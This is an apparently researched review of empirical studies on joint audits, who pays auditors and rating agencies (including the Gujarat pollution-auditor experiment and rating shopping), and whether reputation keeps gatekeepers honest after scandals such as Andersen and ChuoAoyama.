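Zerni and colleagues (2012) studied Swedish companies that chose to have a second auditor. *From joint to single audits* (Holm and Thinggaard, 2018) examined the first years after Denmark abolished mandatory joint audits, while Lesage, Ratzinger-Sakel and Kettunen (2017) looked at a longer period before and after the change. Every French company covered by France's joint audit rule has two auditors, so André and colleagues (2016) compared French companies with British and Italian ones. *Mandatory Joint Audit and Audit Quality* (Garcia-Blandon, Castillo-Merino and colleagues, 2021) compared large companies across Europe.

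| Study | Companies | Audit quality with two firms | Fees with two firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zerni and colleagues | Sweden, 2001–2007: 1,257 yearly records of listed companies, plus samples of private ones | Better | Higher |
| Holm and Thinggaard | Danish listed companies, the year of abolition and the next two | No difference from one big firm | No general difference, according to their separate 2016 study |
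| Lesage and colleagues | Danish listed companies outside finance, 2002–2010 | No difference | 10–25% higher, fading after three years |
| André and colleagues | France, Italy and the UK, 2007–2011 | No difference | About 40% higher in France |
| Garcia-Blandon and colleagues | France and 15 other European countries, 2009–2016: 2,013 yearly records | No difference in accruals, possibly worse on another measure | Not examined |

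The Swedish result is the most favourable to using two auditors, but also the hardest to interpret. Companies with two auditors had smaller abnormal accruals, recognised bad news more quickly than good, and had better credit ratings. But Ratzinger-Sakel and colleagues report that Swedish companies were more likely to hire two firms if board members owned shares or if there was a strong minority shareholder. Such owners may insist on careful accounts whoever the auditor is. Zerni and colleagues matched private companies with similar ones that had a single Big Four auditor, but matching can only remove differences that researchers have measured. The better credit ratings may also partly reflect trust in a second auditor.

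Denmark changed the law for all listed companies at once, which should make the comparison cleaner, but companies still chose when to drop their second auditor. By the end of 2010, 95% of those that Lesage and colleagues studied had done so, leaving few joint audits to compare. Other rules changed too. Listed companies across the European Union had to adopt international accounting standards in 2005, and Garcia-Blandon and colleagues point to new requirements for audit partners to rotate. The fee results are also fragile, since a 2012 draft by Lesage and colleagues found no significant difference in fees over the same years.

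Holm and Thinggaard also surveyed Danish finance chiefs, most of whom thought that one Big Four firm did as good an audit as two firms. Finance chiefs know the auditors' work first-hand, but the auditors are checking their figures.

Comparisons between France and other countries cannot separate the effects of joint audits from those of other national differences. For example, French auditors serve fixed six-year terms and face tighter limits on selling other services to the companies they audit. Either rule could affect both audit quality and fees.

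There may also be a real difference where a study reports none. In Garcia-Blandon and colleagues' sample, abnormal accruals averaged 2.0% of assets at French companies and 2.6% elsewhere. After adjustment for size, debt and other factors, the French figure was about 0.5 percentage points lower, a gap that could be due to chance. The data are compatible with anything from 1.1 points lower, which would be a large improvement, to 0.1 points higher. But French companies seemed more likely to report profits just above a benchmark, which can be a sign that managers adjusted the figures to reach it.

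Reviews that tally such studies share their weaknesses. Velte (2017), in *What do we know about empirical joint audit research?*, counted significant results for and against across 21 studies, without considering how large the effects were. When findings conflicted, Dijkgraaf and colleagues gave more weight to those from frequently cited journals, although citations are a poor guide to whether a particular result is right. The team concluded that the vast majority of studies found no effect on quality.

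An average across hundreds of companies reveals little about rare frauds, which are a main reason for having a second auditor. In the early 2000s, the French media company Vivendi Universal had two auditors, Arthur Andersen and a smaller French firm, Salustro Reydel. Andersen stayed silent about an irregularity in how Vivendi accounted for a deal involving the broadcaster BSkyB, but Salustro disclosed it with the support of the French market authorities. Ratzinger-Sakel and colleagues attribute the disclosure to joint liability, which gave Salustro a strong reason to speak up. This is a single case, and nobody has counted how often a second French auditor kept quiet.

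### Does the smaller firm free-ride?

Deng and colleagues' model predicts that a big-small pair will gather weaker evidence than a big firm alone. In the most direct test, Holm and Thinggaard compared Danish big-small pairs with single big firms and found no difference in abnormal accruals. Their 2016 study of fees gives the prediction some support. When the small firm received less than a quarter of the fees, the joint audit cost more than an audit by one big firm. They suggest that the small firms may have been free-riding, which left the big firms with extra work.

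French studies compare different pairings of auditors, and their findings conflict. Francis and colleagues (2009) used 2003 data on 467 listed companies. Profit-raising abnormal accruals were smallest at companies with two Big Four auditors, larger at those with one, and largest at those with none. The results fit the model, although companies with two Big Four auditors also tend to be larger and more international.

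Lobo and colleagues (2017) found the opposite with a more specific measure. A company that buys a business for more than its net assets are worth records the excess as goodwill, and must write it down if the business loses value. Managers often prefer to delay the write-down. From 2006 to 2009, French companies audited by one Big Four firm and one smaller firm were more likely than those audited by two Big Four firms to write down goodwill when conditions called for it, and they explained the write-down more fully. Marmousez (2009) also found less cautious accounts at companies with two Big Four auditors, and suggested that firms with similar methods and reputations are more inclined to rely on each other.

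Dividing the work evenly may not help either. Haak and colleagues (2018) studied Danish joint audits from 2009 to 2012 and found lower quality when the two firms had similar shares of the work than when one dominated. They thought free-riding or poor coordination might explain this. These studies do not consistently support the prediction about pairs of one big and one small firm, and some suggest that mutual reliance between two equal firms is at least as great a risk.

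An experiment with Dutch auditors avoids the problem of companies choosing their own auditors. Hoos and colleagues (2019) asked senior auditors and partners from a Big Four firm to judge whether a company could stay in business. Some worked under a joint audit, some expected a colleague in their own firm to review their work, and some had no review. Those facing an internal review were the most sceptical, and those in the joint audit were the least. All three groups considered about the same number of facts and took about the same time. Similarly, people checking circuit boards after a robot searched as thoroughly but noticed less. The researchers suspect that auditors in the joint audit felt less accountable because two firms would share the blame. The experiment measured individual judgements, so the two firms together might still have caught more.

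A second opinion from inside the same firm may therefore provide some of the benefit at a lower cost. *Benefits and Costs of Appointing Joint Audit Engagement Partners*, a study of listed Finnish and Swedish companies whose audits had two partners in charge, links this arrangement to better audits without higher fees, but only when the partners worked in the same office and the audit was unusually demanding. However, a second partner from the same firm offers no protection if the firm wants to keep its client happy.

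### When one firm signs for several

In a group audit of a multinational company, one lead firm signs the opinion on the whole group, while other firms may audit the group's subsidiaries, often abroad. Dijkgraaf and colleagues describe a clear hierarchy in which the lead firm instructs the others and takes full responsibility, whereas joint auditors have to agree on their approach. Making one firm responsible avoids splitting the blame, but that firm still depends on evidence the others gathered. Auditing standards govern how closely it must supervise them.

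Local firms may know things that a distant lead firm does not. A senior accounting manager at Randstad, a Dutch staffing company, told Dijkgraaf and colleagues that discussions between two joint auditors do not expose fraud, and that having smaller local firms audit subsidiaries would work better. Randstad already uses such an arrangement, so its manager was defending the company's own choice.

Investors who see only the lead firm's signature may not realise how much of the audit other firms did. The US audit regulator therefore requires lead firms to disclose publicly which other firms did a substantial part of an audit. The disclosure doesn't show how closely the lead firm checked the other firms' work.

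### Britain's proposal and its abandonment

The collapse of the construction company Carillion in January 2018 led to demands for audit reform in Britain. In April 2019 the Competition and Markets Authority recommended joint audits for most of the largest companies, with at least one firm from outside the Big Four. Its main aim was to help smaller firms grow, so that companies would have more choice and the market could withstand the loss of another big firm after Andersen. The authority expected this to take at least five years. It also hoped competition would eventually improve audits.

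Critics objected that the proposal would raise costs and complicate audits, without good evidence that it would improve quality. The audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council, did not support it. Donald Brydon, who led a separate government-commissioned review, declined to consider joint audits as a way to improve quality, because the data were missing. Auditors' views tended to follow their interests. Most of the French Big Four firms that Dijkgraaf and colleagues surveyed said joint audits reduced quality, while most smaller firms said they raised it. IFAC, the international federation of accountancy bodies, calculated that audits cost 10% to 28% more at French companies than at comparable British ones, except at the very largest.

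Evidence from France gives some support to the argument about competition. In 2018 the Big Four earned 72% of the fees for auditing French listed companies, banks and insurers, compared with 90% across the European Union. But the rule seems mainly to have preserved one additional large firm, Mazars. Guo and colleagues (2017) modelled a joint-audit rule and found that requiring an equal split of the work would help smaller firms less than leaving the split open, because large companies would respond by hiring two Big Four firms. The British proposal would have prevented that response, but it would have overridden companies' preferences.

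After consulting on the idea, the government preferred "managed shared audits", in which a smaller firm would audit some of a large company's subsidiaries. The smaller firm would be liable only for its own part, and the lead firm would be responsible for the whole audit. The wider reforms then stalled. According to City AM's *Labour scraps Audit Reform Bill to ‘avoid’ costs on firms*, the previous government shelved the audit bill in November 2023 and Labour revived it after taking power. Grogan-Fenn (2026), in *Regulation Regression*, lists a stronger regulator and more competition among the bill's aims.

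ICAEW's *Government abandons Audit Reform Bill* (2026) reported that the government dropped the bill on January 20, 2026, saying it would cost large companies too much. This left Britain with no requirement for joint or managed shared audits. The Institute for Government, a think tank, called the ministers' reasons "specious" and warned that the regulator's progress since 2018 could be undone. In November 2026, *UK consultation considers wider audit exemption for medium-sized firms* (Umesh, 2026) reported that the government was consulting on letting more companies go without an audit.

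## Experiments and comparisons on who chooses and pays the checker

A French company with two auditors still chooses and pays both, so studies of joint audits reveal little about how much the wish to keep a client sways an auditor. A more direct test is to stop the client from choosing and paying the checker, and see whether the checker's reports change. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes such a test with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India.

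### How Gujarat's plants bought their audits

In 1996 the state's High Court began requiring plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. The plants in the study each hired and paid a private audit firm, which was supposed to visit in three seasons, measure the pollutants in wastewater and chimney gases, and report to the plant and the state regulator. Under rules that looked strict on paper, auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years running, and could lose their certification for a false report.

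Audit prices were low enough to suggest that many auditors were not taking the measurements. Auditors and plants said that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees ($200 to $300), and the average payment plants reported was about 24,000 rupees. A full audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the study, cost around 40,000 rupees to carry out. The regulator thought the reports were too inaccurate to use for enforcement and reviewed them mostly as a formality.

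### Four changes at once

The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. Of these, 240 stayed in the ordinary audit system through 2009 and 2010, and 233 entered a reformed one. In the reformed system, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Engineering colleges then repeated a random 20% of the auditors' pollutant readings, without warning and typically about ten days after the audit visit.

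The fourth change, made in the second year, tied auditors' pay to how closely their readings matched the re-checks. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

The colleges provided a second layer of review. Unlike a French joint auditor reading through the other firm's completed work, they took their own samples at the plant, so an auditor's invented figure could not mislead them.

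### What the auditors reported and what the plants emitted

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-checked a sample of plants in the ordinary system. For particulate matter, an air pollutant, auditors in that system had reported only 7% of plants above the legal limit, while the re-checks found 59% above it. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the re-checks. The re-checks also found more very clean plants than the auditors did. An auditor who measured a very low reading had little reason to raise it, so the pattern suggests that many simply wrote down a figure that would pass without attracting attention.

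The table combines the results for all pollutants.

| Readings within the legal limit | Ordinary system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| According to the re-checks | 56% | 62% |
| According to the auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Gap | 29 points | 5 points |

The reform therefore cut false reports of compliance by about 80% but did not end them. For particulate matter, 39% of auditors' readings in the reformed system still fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of readings from re-checks.

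Some audit firms worked in both systems at the same time. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's readings across the two systems and found that readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance in the reformed one. More honest firms joining the reform therefore cannot explain the result. A lack of skill cannot explain the false reports either, because the same firms could measure accurately when they had a reason to.

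About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution themselves. Average readings were 0.21 standard deviations lower among plants in the reformed system, with most of the reduction in water pollution and no detectable change in air pollution. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts. Those plants had the most to fear from an honest report, since the regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases when a reading was less than 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% when it was over ten times the limit.

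The pollution result is less secure than the reporting result because it depends partly on a few control plants with extreme readings. Capping the top 1% of readings reduces the estimate to 0.11. The researchers kept the extreme values because those plants had a history of violations and other samples from them were also far above average.

### Why the experiment cannot say which change mattered

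Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of the reform depend on one another. If a plant can still choose its auditor, it can pick a lenient one even when a central pool pays the auditor a flat fee, and re-checks alone would not stop a reputation for leniency from being valuable to auditors. Random assignment does little good if the fee is too small to pay for the measurements. This argument is plausible, but the experiment did not test it, because every plant in the reformed system got the whole package and the sample was too small to test each part separately.

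The bonuses may have changed what auditors reported. In the reformed system, reported pollution fell during the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonuses began. There was no such jump in the ordinary system. However, the researchers demonstrated the bonus formula on each auditor's first-year readings, so the auditors learned how accurate they had been just as their pay began to depend on it. In the Berlin experiments, people checked more when they expected feedback on their own work, even without a bonus.

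Weaker evidence suggests that re-checks matter even when the client still pays. Late in the study, auditors who had recently been re-checked at one of their ordinary plants reported more accurately at such plants, perhaps because they realised it could happen again. The experiment cannot rule out that frequent, unannounced re-checks would have achieved much of the improvement without changing who paid.

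The experiment also lasted only two years, and auditors might eventually have found ways to collude with the colleges. The researchers tentatively put the costs at $1,300 per plant and the benefits at $7,300, using assumptions they describe as strong. The method suits some checks better than others. A second team can repeat a pollution reading within days, whereas a credit rating is a forecast that may take years to prove right or wrong. An AI safety test is closer to the pollution reading, provided the second tester has access to the same model. Financial auditors need time to learn a client's books, so the researchers suggest assigning them for longer than a year.

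### When S&P began charging issuers

Nobody has randomly assigned rating agencies to bonds on this scale, so researchers have relied on differences in how agencies earn money. Investors paid for ratings until Moody's began charging issuers in 1970 and S&P did the same in July 1974. For the four years in between, the two agencies rated the same bonds under different payment models.

Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, it gave higher ratings than S&P to the same bonds. After S&P also began charging issuers, its ratings rose by about a fifth of a rating category on average, and the difference disappeared. The increase lowered the interest rate on a bond by roughly 0.1 percentage points, saving the issuer $51,000 a year in 1974 money.

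Comparing S&P's ratings with Moody's rules out economic changes that affected both agencies' ratings alike as the explanation. S&P also raised its ratings only for bonds whose issuers probably paid higher fees or had more to gain from a better grade, which suggests that the conflict of interest caused the increase. The study's main weakness is that it covers one change at one agency, so anything else S&P altered around 1974 could have contributed to the higher ratings.

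Higher ratings are also not necessarily less accurate. An issuer that pays an agency may tell it more in private, and some of the companies that S&P upgraded may have deserved their higher ratings. Some evidence suggests that agencies became better at predicting defaults, relative to investor-paid agencies, after they began charging issuers. Payment by issuers could have inflated some ratings and also given agencies better information.

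### Comparing agencies that live off different customers

A few agencies still sell their ratings to investors. Cornaggia and Cornaggia (2013), in *Estimating the Costs of Issuer-Paid Credit Ratings*, compared Moody's with one of them, Rapid Ratings. Moody's changed its ratings less but was slower to identify companies at risk of default, even after the researchers allowed for its policy of avoiding frequent changes. Rapid Ratings also ranked companies more accurately by risk.

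The comparison has only one agency on each side, so its results could reflect other differences between the two businesses, such as their methods and staff, rather than the payment model. A wider comparison suggests that these other differences matter. *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?* (Qin and Zhou, 2025) compares the corporate bond ratings of three issuer-paid agencies with those of Egan-Jones, which investors paid. S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, while Fitch was more lenient and its accuracy was similar or lower. A study that compared Egan-Jones with only one of these two agencies could therefore have reached opposite conclusions about who should pay, depending on which agency it used. Egan-Jones did update its ratings more often and made fewer large downgrades in a single step, which is closer to the difference in speed that Cornaggia and Cornaggia found.

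### Rating shopping

An issuer can bias published ratings even if no agency is lenient. It can ask several agencies for an opinion and publish only the most favorable one, a practice called rating shopping.

Suppose a security has a 6% chance of default. Each agency studies it honestly and is equally likely to estimate 4%, 6% or 8%, so the agencies are right on average. If the issuer asks three agencies and publishes the lowest estimate, it will publish 4% about 70% of the time and 8% only once in 27 times. The published estimate will average 4.7%.

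The bias grows when a security is harder to assess. In the last column of this table, the agencies are equally likely to estimate 2%, 6% or 10%.

| Agencies the issuer asks | Average published estimate, simple security | Average published estimate, complex security |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| 2 | 5.1% | 4.2% |
| 3 | 4.7% | 3.3% |

In 2009 Skreta and Veldkamp used this effect of complexity to explain why ratings became biased upward only shortly before the crisis, although issuers had been paying for them since the 1970s. Defenders of the agencies commonly cited this delay as evidence that neither payment nor shopping had inflated ratings. Skreta and Veldkamp argued that shopping achieves little while agencies nearly agree, but becomes worthwhile once securities are complex enough for honest estimates to differ.

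Investors could correct for ratings shopping if they knew how many agencies the issuer had asked, but they can't see unpublished opinions. Requiring two published ratings only halves the bias in this example. An issuer that asks three agencies about the complex security and publishes the two lowest estimates still reports an average of 4.7%.

Shopping comes from the issuer's power to choose, so it could continue even if someone else paid. Random assignment would stop it, as it did in Gujarat. Requiring issuers to disclose every opinion they sought would at least expose it. But shopping among honest agencies cannot explain why the agency that Griffin and Tang studied rated more debt AAA than its own model supported. Shopping also gives agencies a reason to become lenient. An agency typically earned its full fee only if the issuer used its rating, so one that was regularly stricter than its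 competitors would do a lot of work for little money.

### Better grades for bigger clients

Efing and Hau (2015), in *Structured Debt Ratings*, tested whether agencies favoured the issuers that gave them the most business. They examined 672 deals backed by mortgages and other loans from 1999 to 2011, nearly all of them European. Moody's, S&P and Fitch had rated these deals in various combinations, giving 1,404 deal-agency pairs. To summarise each agency's view of a deal, the researchers converted the grades of all its tranches into the extra interest that investors normally demanded for such grades.

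The average was 0.10 percentage points. When an issuer gave an agency about four times as much business, the figure fell by 41%, to roughly 0.06. The 41% treats a change in logarithms as a percentage, and an exact conversion gives about 34%. On a $1 billion deal, a 41% reduction would be worth about $400,000 a year to the issuer if investors relied on the grades.

The study compares agencies rating the same issuer, so an issuer's general quality or reputation does not explain the difference. It also adjusts for late payments on the underlying loans and for guarantees. In a larger sample, Moody's left an average of 33% of a deal below AAA, but only 26% for its top tenth of clients, even though more of the loans behind those clients' deals were overdue. The favours were greatest for complex deals and during the boom of 2004 to 2006.

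The main weakness is that causation may run the other way, with better ratings attracting more business. An issuer that shops around for ratings will send most of its business to the agency that honestly takes the most favourable view of its deals, and the data would then show better ratings alongside more business. The method also detects only relative favours, so it would have missed an agency that inflated every client's ratings equally.

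Two other findings make it more likely that leniency is part of the explanation. Efing and Hau cite work by Griffin and Tang showing that the S&P division that issued new ratings applied lower standards than the division that monitored them afterwards. They also quote a 2004 memorandum, from the Justice Department's lawsuit against S&P, that gave the managers responsible for client relationships a role in discussions of rating criteria.

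Baghai and Becker (2018), in *Non-Rating Revenue and Conflicts of Interest*, studied the income that rating agencies in India earn from services other than ratings. Companies that bought these services from an agency received higher ratings from it than companies that did not. They also defaulted more often, and both differences grew with the amount they paid. If the higher ratings had reflected better knowledge of these clients, more defaults should not have followed. But companies chose whether to buy the services, and those heading for trouble may have been keener to buy them.

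### The case for letting issuers pay

The main argument for issuer-pays is that it makes ratings public. An agency funded by subscriptions has to keep its ratings from non-subscribers, or it will have nothing to sell. When the issuer pays, a small saver can see the same rating as a large fund, and other analysts can compare it with what later happened.

Investors who pay for ratings also have conflicts of interest. A fund gains from a high rating on a bond it owns and from a low rating on one it has bet against. If it is allowed to buy only highly rated bonds, it may also want a generous rating for a risky bond that pays well. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest (2018)* describes an experiment in which participants' ratings leaned towards their client's position. The bias was smaller when the rated company's investors were more sophisticated. The researchers call the evidence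 preliminary, but it suggests that having investors pay instead of issuers would replace one conflict with another. According to the Progressive Policy Institute's *Credit Rating Agencies Sending a Clear Signal* (2020), two SEC advisory committees were still examining the agencies' payment models when the pandemic began.

Issuer-paid and investor-paid ratings may work better side by side. Xia (2014), in *Can investor-paid credit rating agencies improve the information quality of issuer-paid rating*, found that S&P's ratings of companies became more responsive to credit risk after Egan-Jones, which investors pay, began covering those companies. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Managerial Information Disclosure* reports that managers also volunteered more bad news once Egan-Jones covered their company, while coverage by S&P had no such association. Egan-Jones did not pick companies at random,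 and it may have started covering them just as investors were becoming worried, which could have made S&P and the managers more careful anyway. If the effect is real, adding a second checker can make the first more careful when different customers pay them.

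## Evidence on whether reputation keeps gatekeepers honest

S&P may have become more careful about companies that Egan-Jones also rated because investors could compare the two grades, which would mean it was protecting its reputation. Rating agencies have long said that they care more about their reputation than about pleasing a paying client. S&P claimed in June 2007 that "reputation is more important than revenues" (Becker and Milbourn, 2011, *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*). Two months earlier, an analyst at one of the main agencies had written in an e-mail that an investment "could be structured by cows and we would rate it" (quoted in Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010, *The Credit Ratings Game*).

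Reputation can keep gatekeepers honest only if customers punish those with damaged reputations and fear of that punishment changes how gatekeepers work. Researchers often treat evidence of punishment as evidence of better conduct, but a gatekeeper may risk the punishment anyway.

### Why an auditor with many clients should resist one of them

The accounting researcher Linda DeAngelo gave the argument its best-known form in 1981. An auditor that already knows a client's books can audit them more cheaply than a newcomer, so it earns more from that client than from a new one. The client can exploit this by threatening to leave unless the auditor approves doubtful accounts. But if the auditor gives in and the public finds out, it may also lose the profits from its other clients. A large firm has more of these profits to lose than a small one, so DeAngelo expected large firms to be more independent.

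Fox compares the extra fee with the expected loss of later income, discounted to its value today. Suppose a gatekeeper can earn an extra $4 million this year by approving a faulty product. Its other business earns $20 million a year, which is worth $200 million today at a discount rate of 10% if it continues indefinitely. Exposure would cost the gatekeeper a quarter of that, or $50 million, and the chance of exposure is 20%. The expected loss is $10 million, so honesty is more profitable. Changing one or two of these numbers can reverse the result.

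| Situation | Gain from approving | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| The original example | $4 million | $10 million |
| The firm has a tenth as much other business | $4 million | $1 million |
| The decision rests with a partner who owns 2% of the firm and would get a $400,000 bonus | $0.4 million | $0.2 million |
| The product is complex and earns a much higher fee | $15 million | $10 million |
| A boom cuts the chance of exposure to 4% | $4 million | $2 million |
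| New competitors will take 70% of the firm's future profits | $4 million | $3 million |

### When one partner depends on one client

DeAngelo treats the firm as a single decision-maker. Fox points out that the partner who approves a client's accounts bears at most a fraction of the damage to the firm's reputation, and that this fraction shrinks as the firm grows. A partner in a larger firm can therefore have less at stake, even though the firm itself has more to lose.

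Fox takes an example from Coffee's account of Andersen's work for WorldCom, a telecoms company that collapsed in 2002. In a brainstorming session, the audit team concluded that WorldCom's managers would be most likely to exaggerate profits by recording expenses as assets. That tactic was central to the fraud, but the auditors did not test for it, because they hoped to win more consulting work. A firm can guard against this by sending difficult judgements for review by experienced colleagues who have no close ties to the client. Andersen had such a group, but its influence had declined, and Andersen's Enron team appears not to have needed its clearance.

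A similar problem could arise if a local office earns much of its income from one client. *Does Size Matter?* (2000) tested whether auditors report more leniently for clients that are large relative to the local office, and found the reverse. Among companies in possible distress, larger clients were more likely to receive a warning that they might not survive. In a broader sample, larger clients had smaller accruals, which left managers less room to manipulate profits. The study attributes this caution to concern for reputation. However, auditors who fail to warn that a large client might collapse can also face a larger lawsuit, and in the United States concern for reputation is hard to separate from fear of being sued.

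### Complex products, booms and trusting buyers

Bolton and colleagues modelled a rating agency that privately learns whether a product looks good or bad. The issuer pays only if it publishes the rating, and it has no reason to publish a bad one. The agency therefore gives a false good rating whenever the fee exceeds the expected loss from damage to its reputation.

In the model, investors can discover the lie only if the product defaults. Suppose good and bad products are equally common, the agency's private assessments are right 80% of the time, bad products default 25% of the time, and good ones never do. An agency that hides a bad result then has a 20% chance of exposure (0.8 × 0.25). If a boom reduces the default rate of bad products to 5%, the chance falls to 4%, as in the table.

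Trusting investors also make a false rating more profitable. Sophisticated investors understand when an agency has an incentive to rate everything highly, and they ignore its ratings. Trusting investors buy more at a higher price, which allows the agency to charge the issuer more. Even competent investors may trust ratings. For example, a pension fund manager whose pay hardly depends on the fund's returns has little reason to investigate. Bolton and colleagues cite evidence that ratings of mortgage securities were least accurate at the peak of the housing boom, as the model predicts.

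Becker and Milbourn also summarise a 2009 model by Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet, in which an agency may build a reputation by rating accurately and later exploit it by selling inflated ratings. In the model, the agency has less incentive to rate accurately when more of its business comes from complex products. Moody's profits tripled between 2002 and 2006 as the market for such products grew. Becker and Milbourn add that rapid growth strengthens the temptation to inflate ratings if the growth is temporary, because the profits from inflating them now are then large compared with what the agency can expect to earn later.

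Bolton and colleagues assume that after a default, investors can tell a lie from an honest mistake, though they concede that this is difficult in practice. After 2008, for example, the rating agencies said in their defence that they had misjudged house prices along with almost everyone else. The less able investors are to tell the difference, the less an agency gains from being honest.

### Andersen, KPMG and ChuoAoyama

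If investors value an auditor's reputation, damage to it should lower the share prices of the auditor's other clients, because their accounts have become less believable. Some of those clients should also switch auditors. Researchers have looked for both effects after scandals in three countries.

**Andersen.** On January 10, 2002, Andersen admitted that its staff had destroyed documents from the Enron audit. *Shredded Reputation* (Chaney and Philipich, 2002) found that the shares of Andersen's other clients fell over the next three days, and that those of clients of its Houston office, which had audited Enron, fell more. *The market reaction to Arthur Andersen's role in the Enron scandal* (Nelson, Price and Rountree, 2008) put the average loss at about $37 million per client, or more than $10 billion for all 284 clients.

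But Nelson and colleagues attributed the losses to other news. Oil prices fell sharply at the same time, and Andersen's clients were in a different mix of industries from the other big audit firms' clients. Together, these explained why Andersen's clients did worse than other companies and why its Houston clients did worst. Two other Enron-related events also gave little sign of a reputation effect. Skinner and Srinivasan (2012), in *Audit Quality and Auditor Reputation*, cite a later study that found losses among Andersen's clients outside the United States, so the dispute is not entirely settled.

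Andersen's chief executive acknowledged in late January 2002 that the firm had lost business over Enron, according to CNN/Money's *CEO: Andersen lost clients* (2002). However, Skinner and Srinivasan, citing earlier research, report that 95% of the clients that switched did so after prosecutors indicted the firm in March. By then a client might have left because it doubted Andersen's audits or because it expected to need a new auditor soon. Fox reports Coffee's view that Andersen would eventually have gone out of business even without the indictment.

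Another weakness of American studies is that investors can sue a US auditor, so they may value a big audit firm partly as a source of compensation. When the firm gets into trouble, its clients' shares could fall because that compensation looks less secure. German law limits how much auditors have to pay, so Weber, Willenborg and Zhang studied KPMG's German clients in *Does Auditor Reputation Matter?* (2008), after an accounting scandal at ComROAD, a company KPMG audited. These clients' shares fell by 3% relative to what the researchers expected, and by more at companies that probably had a greater need for a reliable audit.

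More clients than usual also left KPMG that year, mostly small, recently listed companies like ComROAD. Skinner and Srinivasan point out that KPMG may have dropped some of them to reduce its risk.

In Japan, where lawsuits against auditors were almost unknown, PwC's affiliate ChuoAoyama audited the cosmetics company Kanebo, which had overstated its income by about $1.9 billion over five years. Former ChuoAoyama auditors pleaded guilty to taking part in the fraud, and in May 2006 the financial regulator ordered a two-month suspension of the firm, starting in July. PwC renamed most of the firm Misuzu and moved some of its clients to a smaller new affiliate, Aarata.

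Skinner and Srinivasan found that the number of listed companies using ChuoAoyama or its successors fell from 469 to 362 within a year, a loss of 23%. Larger and faster-growing companies were more likely to leave, which fits the idea that the companies that most needed a good audit cared most about the auditor's reputation. None of the companies that moved to an unrelated firm kept an audit partner who had signed their accounts the year before, so they were not just following trusted auditors to a new employer. Clients did follow their auditors in 2007, after another scandal led to Misuzu's closure.

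The suspension also made it easier for clients to leave, because Japanese companies are required to have an auditor at all times and many had to find a temporary replacement anyway. Even so, about two-thirds of the clients that the researchers could trace returned to the suspended firm, including 99 that had apparently gone without an auditor for two months.

The effect on share prices was harder to detect. Across 11 damaging events, the clients' shares returned on average 0.15 percentage points a day less than expected, which could be due to chance. Skinner and Srinivasan concluded that there was little evidence of a material loss. But each event covered three trading days, so if none overlapped, the shortfall adds up to about 5%, and the data are compatible with anything from no loss to a loss of about 10%. About half of the 5% came from a single event, when PwC sent staff from the United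 States and Britain to correct the firm's problems.

| Audit firm | Effect on other clients' shares | Clients that left | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andersen | Average loss of $37 million per client in three days | 95% of the switches followed the indictment | Oil prices fell at the same time |
| KPMG Germany | 3% fall | More than usual, mostly small companies | KPMG may have dropped risky clients |
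| ChuoAoyama | Shortfall of 0.15 points a day around 11 events | 23% | The suspension made it easier to leave |

In Japan, as in the United States, most clients stayed until the authorities acted. Kanebo disclosed the size of its fraud in April 2005, before the annual meetings at which Japanese companies usually choose their auditors. ChuoAoyama still kept 469 of its 471 clients, or replaced those it lost. A study of British audit failures from 1987 to 1994, cited by Skinner and Srinivasan, found that clients generally did not drop the auditors involved.

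Smaller embarrassments may also have some effect. *Does the Business Press Inform Investors of the Value of Big 4* (2020) links critical press coverage of a Big Four firm to same-day falls in its clients' share prices and more shareholder votes against reappointing the firm. Both are mild penalties compared with losing a client.

### Whether fear of punishment changes conduct

Earlier scandals did not prevent the ones that ruined Andersen and ChuoAoyama. Andersen's reputation had suffered from its audits of Waste Management, Sunbeam and the Baptist Foundation of Arizona, and it settled lawsuits over the three for a total of $354 million. ChuoAoyama or its predecessor had been implicated in frauds at a retailer, a securities firm and a bank. But scandals are a biased sample, because an auditor who refuses to sign false accounts for fear of exposure may leave no scandal to study.

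PwC's response in Japan shows that concern for reputation can change conduct once the damage has begun. PwC retrained ChuoAoyama's staff, considered setting up a separate firm over the objections of the local leadership, and eventually gave up much of its Japanese business. However, most of this happened after prosecutors had searched ChuoAoyama's offices.

Studies of rating agencies come closer to measuring everyday conduct. Covitz and Harrison (2004), in *Testing Conflicts of Interest at Bond Rating Agencies with Market Anticipation*, examined about 2,000 rating changes by Moody's and S&P and the prices of the companies' bonds. If an agency delays a downgrade to please an issuer, investors often learn the bad news elsewhere, and the bond's price falls before the rating does. They used such patterns to test whether the agencies were favoring issuers or protecting their own reputations, and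 found strong evidence that concern for reputation dominated.

Their data cover corporate bonds and end in 2002, before the boom in mortgage securities. An agency could have protected its reputation in the corporate bond market while inflating ratings elsewhere. Corporate bonds are easier for outsiders to judge because companies publish accounts, whereas the issuer of a complex security can withhold the information another analyst would need.

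### What happened as Fitch grew

A gatekeeper that expects to earn less in the future has less reason to protect its reputation. Becker and Milbourn tested this using the growth of Fitch, which had long been much smaller than Moody's and S&P. In the median industry, Fitch issued fewer than one in ten corporate bond ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007. Fitch grew faster in some industries than in others, so they could compare how Moody's and S&P behaved where competition increased more and where it increased less.

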